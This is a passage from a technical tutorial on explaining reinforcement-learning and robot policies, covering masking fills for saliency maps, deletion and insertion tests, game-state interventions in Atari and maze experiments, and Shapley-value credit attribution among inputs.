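OpenVLA gave nearly the same result with every fill used to cover the robot. Its average success across four sets of LIBERO tasks was 69.5% without a mask, and every fill lowered it by at least 66 percentage points.

The order of the fills from mildest to harshest can change, and mosaic is not always the mildest. On a set of tasks called LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA succeeded 70.0% of the time without a mask. With the gripper covered, it succeeded 72.0% of the time under black, 3.7% under mosaic and 1.0% under background colour. Sometimes the choice of fill makes little difference. On Simpler, another simulated benchmark, X-VLA succeeded 79.2% of the time without a mask and between 76.0% and 77.1% with the robot covered, across all the fills tested.

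### How to check a map or a ranking

Covering almost any part of the input can change a policy's output, so a saliency map needs its own test. *RISE* (2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers, deletion and insertion. Both first rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.

Zuo and colleagues used deletion to compare VisionMask with the blur method. Deletion covers the pixels that a method's map ranks as most important first. If the map is good, the probability of the original answer should fall quickly, so the area under its curve is small. Suppose a picture has four patches and the probability starts at 0.9. If covering the patches in one map's order lowers it to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the average height of the curve is 0.36. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.74, so the first map is better. Insertion starts with everything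 covered and uncovers the most important pixels first, so a good map gives a large area.

The two tests can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real picture and stays close to it at first, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary one, such as a black rectangle. The paper also finds that sharply focused maps tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in more secondary information early. Either score therefore depends partly on a map's style. Both tests also need a fill, so they have the same problem they are supposed to detect.

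Random controls help separate the effect of covering a particular region from the effect of covering anything at all. The control for a map is a random ranking of the same pixels, and the control for a single region is a mask of the same size and shape placed elsewhere. Shi and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison between parts of the robot. Averaged over the four LIBERO sets, covering the gripper in the background colour lowered π0.5's score by 52.9 points, while covering the rest of the robot the same way lowered it by 7.0, so the effect is clearly not just a reaction to a patch of background colour. For OpenVLA, the drops were 52.3 and 46.5 points, which give much less reason to single out the gripper. The two regions differ in size, though, so masks of equal size would be a better control.

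Another check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers, changes the network instead of the picture. It replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the map each time. A map that barely changes cannot reflect what the network learned, and may show little more than the edges in the picture. Huber and colleagues report that some methods commonly used for classifiers failed this check. Passing it shows only that a map depends in some way on the learned weights, so the map may still rank the inputs incorrectly.

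### Five methods on four Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied both weight randomisation and insertion to game-playing policies. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and tested five methods on 1,000 frames from each game:

- Occlusion, which slides a square of one colour across the frame
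- The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues
- SARFA, described in the previous section
- RISE, introduced in the paper of that name, which covers many random combinations of regions and averages the results
- LIME, in three versions that divide the frame into regions differently

The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose those that scored well on the insertion test and took no more than three seconds to compute a map. This gave each method a fair chance to do well.

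Most of the maps changed considerably when the weights were random, but the blur method's maps changed little when only the output layer was random, even though this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Using black instead of a blur made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. This supports the objection in the previous section that the original score can pick up changes unrelated to the agent's choice. LIME's maps also stayed suspiciously similar on one of three measures, probably because its maps for a given frame always have the same region boundaries, whatever the network computes.

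The insertion test uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with those the map ranked highest. The researchers ran it with the covered area black and again with it filled with random values. They measured the Q-value of the agent's original action, which depends heavily on how good the situation is in general, and the advantage, which is roughly how much better that action is than the situation's overall value. They used a random map as the control.

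The results depended heavily on the fill. These are the average scores for Q-values in Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Covered area black | Covered area random |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Occlusion was excellent or worse than chance, depending on whether its colour suited the test. SARFA showed the same pattern on the advantage. With black circles, it scored 1.70 on the black test and −0.74 on the random one. With blurred circles, it scored only 0.23 on the black test and 1.12 on the random one, even though blurring is supposed to avoid dependence on an arbitrary colour. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map mainly shows how sensitive the agent is to the kind of change used to make the map.

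No method was best everywhere. With black fills, occlusion was strongest for Q-values in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and SARFA was strongest for the advantage in every game except Breakout. LIME did best on most measures in Breakout. RISE came closest to working under all conditions, but it scored well below the best method whenever that method's fill suited the test. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat every method on the advantage with random fill until the researchers changed the fills used to make the maps.

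The score can affect the value estimate without affecting the next move, like the distance on the road signs in the earlier example. None of the SARFA maps that the researchers examined highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did.

The insertion scores have their own weakness, because a map can get a high score by selecting pixels that produce inflated Q-values when shown against black. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the agent's Q-value for the complete frame, so every curve ends at 1. An average score of 3.08 therefore means that the agent often gave partly covered frames a much higher value than the complete frame. The scores also varied widely from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a method that does well on average may still give a poor map of a particular frame.

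### Choosing a replacement for a question

The right replacement depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out how a robot will cope with a broken sensor, the best choice is whatever the broken sensor would output, whether that is zeros, static or the last reading repeated. Such inputs may be absent from the policy's training data, but that is acceptable in this test because a real sensor failure would produce them too.

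Most other questions are about normal behaviour, so the replacement should change as little as possible besides the information of interest. A value shuffled in from other observations tests whether the policy's calculation uses an input at all. A value consistent with the other inputs tests whether the input adds any information beyond them. For testing the effect of an object's presence, a believable background is a better replacement than a black square. If a simulator is available, removing the object from the game is better still, because the rest of the picture then adjusts to its absence. If the policy was trained with masks, the same kind of mask is the natural choice.

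The experiment is worth repeating with different replacements. Each has its own side effects, so a result that appears with several replacements is unlikely to be caused by any one of them. The order of the inputs' importance may be more stable than the size of their effects. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) ranked a robot policy's inputs under average, grey, blurred and noisy replacements. The correlations between the rankings were 0.73 to 0.82, although the sizes of the effects depended on the replacement.

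If several replacements are tried, they should differ in their likely side effects. Black, grey and the average colour all produce flat patches with sharp edges, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between a flat patch and a shuffled value. OpenVLA failed with all three fills when the robot was hidden, but all three also removed something that had been in view throughout the model's training. Disagreement between replacements can also be useful. X-VLA's results suggest that a rough outline of the arm is enough for it, and a researcher could test this by drawing the outline in the wrong place and watching where the robot reaches.

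## Does changing the game itself confirm what a saliency map suggests?

In Breakout, a saliency map may highlight the area around a tunnel, the gap that the ball has cut through the wall of bricks. A ball that gets through can destroy many bricks from behind, so the map could suggest that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. Moving the tunnel in the game tests this more directly, because the map only shows how the agent responds to altered pixels.

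Atrey and colleagues argued for testing saliency maps by changing the game itself. An Atari game keeps a state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks. At each step it draws a frame from that state, and the policy receives the frame. Blurs and masks change the frame after the game draws it, which usually creates a picture that no state of the game could produce. If a researcher changes the state instead, the game draws the new frame by its usual rules.

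Pixels are also a poor guide to concepts, because many concepts can share the same pixels. A patch that covers the tunnel also covers missing bricks and a particular part of the screen, so the policy's response to the patch could come from any of these.

### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues sort changes by what they alter.

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
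|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the player to a new position |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causal models. It describes an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter, as a thick finger might press two keys at once.

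Most saliency methods distort the input. Semantics-preserving changes are more useful for testing a claim, because we can predict that an agent that has learned a concept should still respond to it as long as the concept is present. Whether a change preserves the concept depends on the claim. For instance, shifting the bricks sideways preserves "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel above the paddle".

### How often did researchers test their readings?

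To find out how researchers used saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the work behind four types of map. They found 46 map-based claims about agents in 11 of those papers. In all 46, researchers treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

One of those three concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised its routes. The researchers added a pellet next to a path the agent had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it. Other claims could hardly be tested. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that.

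Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. An experiment can then contradict the claim.

The survey ends in 2019, so it cannot describe later practice. Beylier and colleagues, who cite it, included behavioural tests in their method because attention profiles alone cannot show that a policy uses a feature. The test with recoloured Breakout bricks, described earlier, was one of these.

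### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses they had formed from watching saliency maps. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set any part of the state. They made saliency maps for each altered state using gradients, the blur method and the removal of whole objects.

Their first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and sends the ball towards it. To test this, they shifted all the bricks sideways. If the agent responded to the tunnel itself, the highlight on the saliency map should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but neither this nor mirroring the scene restored the original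 saliency pattern.

The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was. This is evidence against a general response to tunnels, but the agent could still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them. The experiment measured only the saliency maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so it can't show whether the agent does this.

The second experiment used Amidar, a game in which the player must cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to look up the next move on a memorised route. The researchers altered the score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

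| Manipulation | Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Set to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random | Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

All four manipulations reduced the reward, by differing amounts and usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the normal game. The table's correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency are all weak. According to the paper's text, all but one are statistically insignificant, but in its detailed results only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). With 1,000 steps, even a weak correlation can pass a significance test, so its size is more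 informative. The largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

Changing the score lowered the agent's rewards, which confirms that the score mattered to this agent, as the saliency map suggested. The map could not show how the agent used the score or which changes would lower rewards the most. The lower rewards are consistent with a memorised route but do not prove it, because the score never dropped to zero halfway across the board in training, and the agent may just have responded badly to an unfamiliar input.

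The third experiment tested whether the agent had learned to detect nearby threats, because enemies close to the player seemed more salient than distant ones. The object maps gave this little support. Across the five enemies, saliency had no consistent relationship with distance in 1,000 frames of normal play. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations between saliency and distance were between −0.063 and 0.039.

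In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer during normal play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers set the distances themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. Something else that varies with distance in normal play, such as the enemy's place on the board, could have produced the original pattern.

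These results cast doubt on the inference that an agent has learned the concept people see in a highlighted region. They come from two games and one type of agent, so they do not show how often that inference fails. The maps are still useful as a source of hypotheses. Few people would have thought to change the score in Amidar without a map, and the score turned out to matter.

### The hidden opponent in Pong

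Changing the game state can also reveal that an agent relies on a shortcut even though its saliency map looks sensible. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found such a shortcut in Pong. Their conventional agents, which learned from the screen image, won by an average of 16.4 points in games played to 21. Saliency maps of such agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a person would expect a good player to follow.

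The first clue came from another type of agent, which turns the screen into a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses its action with a decision tree that people can read. In Pong, the tree placed the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

An agent can use the opponent's paddle to track the ball because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

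The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both types of agent fell to the level of random play. The agents that had dominated the normal game could no longer return the ball, although it was still on the screen.

The agents' scores may have dropped simply because they had never encountered a screen without the opponent's paddle, but other evidence makes reliance on the paddle as a shortcut a better explanation. The researchers had used the decision tree to identify the paddle as a likely shortcut before they hid it. They also trained readable agents without any information about the opponent, and these could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden paddle, so the task doesn't require that information.

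In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) also tried a gentler change, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. All the usual objects stay on the screen, and the change breaks only the link between the opponent and the ball.

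### Do agents cope with easier games?

Blüml and colleagues extended this approach in HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations across more than 33 Atari games. Most of the variations make the game easier, so if an agent does badly in them, added difficulty can't be the reason. One variation stops all the cars in Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road. Another removes the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

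To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bankheist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze.

The agents mostly got worse. Even those trained with IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based algorithm, lost more than 50% of their performance in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects were largely unaffected by colour changes but still did badly when the rules changed.

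Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and because they expected people to do as well or better, so the 10 out of 15 cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail in easier games. In a broader test across 17 games, every type of agent did worse overall, but the IMPALA agents still scored above expert humans on average.

Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops in score as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts. Their argument is good for Pong, where they can name the cue, but weaker for many other games, because a drop in score does not identify the input behind it. An agent trained only on moving traffic may have learned to time its crossings correctly and still respond badly to a row of parked cars, because nothing in its training taught it that a stopped car is harmless. People know this from experience outside the game.

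### Cheese or corner?

An agent that goes straight to the wrong place is easier to interpret than one whose performance collapses. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a policy that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right led to nearly the same place.

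Mini and colleagues placed the cheese at random in new mazes. They kept only mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner, and excluded mazes with the cheese in its old area. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs. In many of the others, it headed for the corner instead.

The choice was partly predictable. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. They used three distances:

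- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the path
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The policy was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising, because an ideal maze solver's behavior would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that the policy responds to cheese that looks close, even if walls make the route long.

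But the effects of the three distances are hard to separate, because moving the cheese changes all three at once and two of the distances the researchers considered had a correlation of 0.886. They therefore started with six related distances, repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and kept the three whose effects never changed direction. They are confident that the number of steps affects the decision and more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square. Accuracy fell only to 81.9% without the number of steps and to 81.7% without that straight-line distance.

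To check that the cheese's position drove the behaviour, the researchers also found 11 channels inside the network, each a grid of activity covering the maze, that seemed to track the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The policy therefore uses information about the cheese's position from these channels, though they also affect its choices in other ways. Moving the cheese itself steered the policy more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

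### Counting failures by cause

A total score shows that an agent did worse but not what went wrong. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, the agent has to dodge spinning saws and moving enemies, and a failed run usually has an identifiable cause. Researchers used these causes of failure to check their account of a trained CoinRun network. They had found patterns of activity in one layer that seemed to represent particular obstacles. They edited the next layer's weights to ignore one of these patterns, which should make the agent blind to that obstacle without affecting its other abilities.

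They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with saws invisible in the game | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

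The first edit had the effect the researchers predicted. Collisions with saws became about 34 times as common, and other failures did not increase. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

The last row changes the game itself by making the saws invisible, and it shows how incomplete the first edit was. An agent that could not detect saws would hit them in about 32% of levels, but the edited agent hit them in only 12.76%. The network must have other ways of detecting saws besides the pattern the researchers removed. Without this comparison, readers could easily have mistaken the rise from 0.37% to 12.76% for near-total blindness to saws.

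Making the saws invisible also avoids a problem with hiding the opponent in Pong. The opponent's paddle is normally on screen, so hiding it produces an unusual image, but the agent saw many CoinRun screens without saws during training.

### What a changed game cannot settle

All these experiments need a simulator that researchers can edit. The code of the original Atari games is not public, so HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo it can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it cannot move the ladders, because their positions are not stored there. To remove such limits, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch for *JAXtari* (2026). In the new versions, researchers can move the ladders, redraw the characters or turn a bonus into a penalty. Agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again mostly did worse when the researchers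 modified the games.

The rewritten games differ slightly from the originals, which is enough to stop a trained policy from transferring. A researcher who wants to study an existing Atari agent therefore has to train a new one in the rewritten game and study that instead. Training for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. For a robot in a real kitchen, someone has to move the objects by hand. Sometimes careful image editing is enough. Atrey and colleagues point out that they could have shifted the Breakout bricks by editing the frames, without access to the game's state.

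One change can also alter several things at once, even in a perfect simulator. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) faced this problem in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, which studies an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They wanted to know whether the agent's value estimate reflected this rule or merely rose whenever a diamond was in view.

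Just adding a pickaxe to the agent's inventory would have been misleading, because it would have made the diamond collectable and also made the episode look further along. Each type of achievement earns a reward only once per episode, and the agent's value estimate generally fell as its inventory filled up, apparently because a full inventory means that few rewards are left. An agent with the right materials could also make a pickaxe on the spot, so a diamond might raise the estimate even before the agent had a pickaxe.

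Naderi and colleagues left out the states that contained those materials. They compared four versions of each remaining state, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, with each alone, and with neither. The version with both had the highest estimate in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the estimate reflects the combination and not just the presence of a diamond, but it is not evidence about how the agent chooses its actions.

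The hardest problem is telling whether an agent's behaviour changes because it relied on the altered input or because the new situation is unfamiliar. Changing the game's state avoids the visual artefacts of blurs and masks, but it can still produce frames that the agent could not have met in training, such as a score of 3,000 at the start of Amidar or a road full of parked cars instead of moving traffic.

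The best protection against mistaking a reaction to unfamiliar input for reliance is to predict a specific behaviour, as with the robot instructions that named a different object. In the maze, an agent that relied on the corner should walk there, and the agent often did. Confusion alone would not explain that. The corresponding test in Pong would be to draw the opponent's paddle at the wrong height. If the agent's paddle moved to match it while the ball went elsewhere, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation.

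## How is credit divided among inputs that overlap or combine?

In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle carry nearly the same information. The agents described earlier needed the opponent's paddle. An agent that could use either cue would have kept playing with either one removed, so a researcher who removed them only one at a time might have concluded that it needed neither.

The leave-one-out score is the drop in the outcome when one input is removed and all the others remain. It gives too little credit to overlapping inputs and too much to inputs that work only in combination.

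### A label, a display and ten rooms

Suppose a robot delivers each parcel to one of ten rooms. It sees a label on the parcel and a display on the wall, and it guesses when it can't tell which room is right. In case A, the label and the display both show the room number, so either is enough. In case B, the label shows a colour and the display lists the room for each colour, so the robot needs both.

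| Success rate with | Neither | Label only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Case B, both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The leave-one-out score for an input is the success rate in the last column minus the success rate with that input removed. In case A, each input scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although the two together raise success from 0.1 to 0.9. In case B, each scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Those scores add up to 1.6, twice the total gain of 0.8, so they can't be read as portions of the robot's success.

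An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. With two inputs there are two orders. In case A, whichever input comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. In case B, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.8, so each also gets 0.4. The shares now add up to the real gain of 0.8. But they are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from them whether losing the display would be harmless or disastrous.

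The interaction term separates the two cases. It is the joint effect of the inputs minus the sum of their solo effects:

I = v(both) − v(label) − v(display) + v(neither)

Here v is the success rate with the inputs in brackets. Case A gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and case B gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8. A negative value indicates that the inputs are redundant, and a positive value indicates that they are complementary. The interaction term doesn't measure how much each input contributes alone, and it is also zero when neither input has any effect.

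With two inputs, an input's leave-one-out score is its solo effect plus the whole interaction, and its Shapley value is its solo effect plus half the interaction. With any number of inputs, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved (*InstaSHAP*, 2025).

An interaction near zero can also be misleading. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) points out that the term is a balance of complementarity against redundancy, so the two can cancel. Suppose half of the robot's deliveries are like case A and half like case B. The average success rates are then 0.1 with neither input, 0.5 with either one and 0.9 with both. The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are both 0.4 for each input, and the interaction is zero. The label and the display seem to make separate, additive contributions, but they do not do so in any single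 delivery. Computing the interaction for each kind of situation before averaging helps avoid this cancellation.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The second is what i adds to C. The formula can also divide credit among things other than inputs, such as the phases of a robot's episode.

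Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the outcome with all inputs and the outcome with none.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set of other inputs get equal shares.
- Nullity: an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

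Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the gain equally among all inputs satisfies those three and still gives credit to an input that does nothing.

In a parliament of 100 seats where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two, any two parties have a majority. Whichever party joins second completes the majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible joining orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The leave-one-out score would be zero for all three, because the other two still have a majority when any one party leaves.

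The same parliament shows why interactions are harder to summarise with three players. Without C, parties A and B need each other, and their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. When C has already joined, either is enough, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The Shapley interaction index averages the two, giving zero. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) also interprets this index as the change in one player's Shapley value when the other goes from absent to always present. Researchers have not agreed on a single index for larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several and finds that the Shapley interaction index, for example, lacks the efficiency property, so its scores need not add up to the total.

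### Behaviour, prediction and performance

The formula works for any v, so the axioms don't settle what to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three targets for a policy:

- Behaviour: v is the probability of a chosen action when the policy knows only some of its inputs.
- Prediction: v is the estimate of the return when the estimator knows only some of the inputs.
- Performance: v is the return the policy really collects when it has to act on only some of its inputs.

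For performance, the 2023 paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* hides the inputs only in the state being explained and lets the policy see everything in other states. It also defines a global version that hides the inputs in every state.

Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to the value function to learn what makes an agent perform well. The 2023 paper uses a grid of four squares in two rows to show why this fails. The agent starts on either square of the bottom row, and the best move is always north. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. The inputs are the agent's column x and row y.

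For the bottom-left square, the best prediction without either coordinate is the average over all four squares, 8.5. Knowing only the column leaves the prediction at 8.5, because each column has one square from each row. Knowing the row lowers it to 8, whether or not the column is also known. The row's share is therefore ½ [(8 − 8.5) + (8 − 8.5)] = −0.5, and the column's is 0.

Neither coordinate contributes to the agent's performance, because the agent goes north whichever coordinates it observes, and its return from that square is always 8. The value function predicts the return of a policy that acts with all its inputs. Hiding an input from the value function changes its prediction but not the agent's actions.

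An input can also matter to performance but get no credit for the predicted return. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets zero credit for the prediction. But in one position where the agent must block the opponent's line or lose, the performance version gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, which show the agent where to block.

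An input's credit for behaviour can also differ from its credit for performance. In the car example, the car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 10. Both routes from the first junction are equally long, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. Beechey and colleagues hide an input by averaging the policy's action probabilities over the states it visits that have the same values for the remaining inputs. This gives the following Shapley values:

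| Quantity explained | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| First junction, probability of turning right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction, predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First junction, return achieved | 0 | 0 |
| Second junction, probability of turning left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second junction, predicted return | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second junction, return achieved | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last row works like case A. The right turn-off returns 9 and the wrong one −1, so guessing earns 4 on average. Either half of the sign is enough to identify the junction, so the first half added raises the return from 4 to 9 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each half gets (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5.

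The predicted-return values for each input cancel out across the two junctions. Beechey and colleagues prove that the values for both behaviour and prediction always cancel when averaged over the states the policy visits, because they measure departures from that same average. Ranking inputs over a whole task therefore requires averaging the absolute values or using performance, which has a different baseline.

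An input's share of the credit for performance can also be negative. In the Taxi task, an agent has to pick up a passenger and drive them to a destination. Before the pick-up, knowing the destination lowers the return, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location tends to head for the destination too early.

For the same task, the 2023 paper reported that the taxi's y coordinate mattered much more than its x coordinate. It gave the plausible explanation that not knowing y could lead to a penalized pick-up attempt in the wrong place. In 2025 its authors reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. Their explanation had considered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over, and an explanation based on such a selection can fit almost any value.

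### Can an unused input earn credit?

The car never uses the distance on the sign, yet the table gives the distance half the credit for every turn. This happens because conditional removal averages over matching states, and on this route a distance of 10 miles always comes with an arrow pointing right.

The alternative is independent removal, which replaces the hidden input with its values from other moments, as in the example of the obstacle gauges. With the direction hidden and the distance still at 10 miles, the policy receives an arrow pointing right half the time and left the other half. It turns right with probability 0.5, the same as with both inputs hidden. The direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets 0, which is correct for this car. But the calculation includes a sign that points left and shows 10 miles, which doesn't exist on the route. This does no harm here because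 the car ignores the distance, but a neural network might respond to such a sign unpredictably.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent removal by treating a model's inputs as causes of its output. To measure a cause's effect, one sets it to a value and keeps the other inputs distributed as usual instead of letting them shift to match. In their example, which resembles the two gauges, a model outputs one input and ignores an exact copy of it. When both inputs are 1, conditional removal gives the ignored copy a share of 1/4, and independent removal gives it zero. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also concludes on causal grounds that the conditional approach is unsound.

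Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional removal, partly with an experiment in which the right answer is known. They generated points with 20 features that were all noisy readings of one hidden bit. In 1% of the points, the first five features read the opposite bit, which made those points outliers. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five highest shares. Independent removal got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional removal made far fewer errors. Independent removal erred because it mixed features from different points, which created new outliers that the detector responded to.

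Frye and colleagues also show that independent removal can miss a dependence that matters. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it so that it no longer depended on the column for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Independent removal gave sex a share of zero in the adjusted network, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks. If other columns reveal a person's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without using the column for sex.

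Another test compared the conditional shares of one fixed model with shares computed by retraining a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten inputs, and the two sets of shares agreed. So for a model that has learned its task well, conditional removal, like retraining, approximately measures how informative each input is about the right answer.

Chen and colleagues tested independent and conditional removal on two practical problems. In the first, loan applicants tried to lower their predicted risk by changing the features with the highest shares of credit. They did much better with the shares from independent removal, because conditional removal can credit a feature the model doesn't use, and changing that feature doesn't change the prediction. In the second, the aim was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional removal identified more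 of them, because the model had kept only some genes from each correlated group, and conditional removal can also credit the ones it left out.

Beechey and colleagues choose conditional removal for policies. They argue that a policy's response to a state that cannot exist has no clear meaning, and that neural networks usually make some use of every input, so few inputs are truly ignored. Both points are fair, but conditional shares also depend on which states the policy visits. Suppose the car also passes a third junction, as often as the other two, where the sign points left and shows 10 miles. The distance's share in the decision to turn right at the first junction then falls from 0.25 to 0.08, although the car still steers by the same rule.

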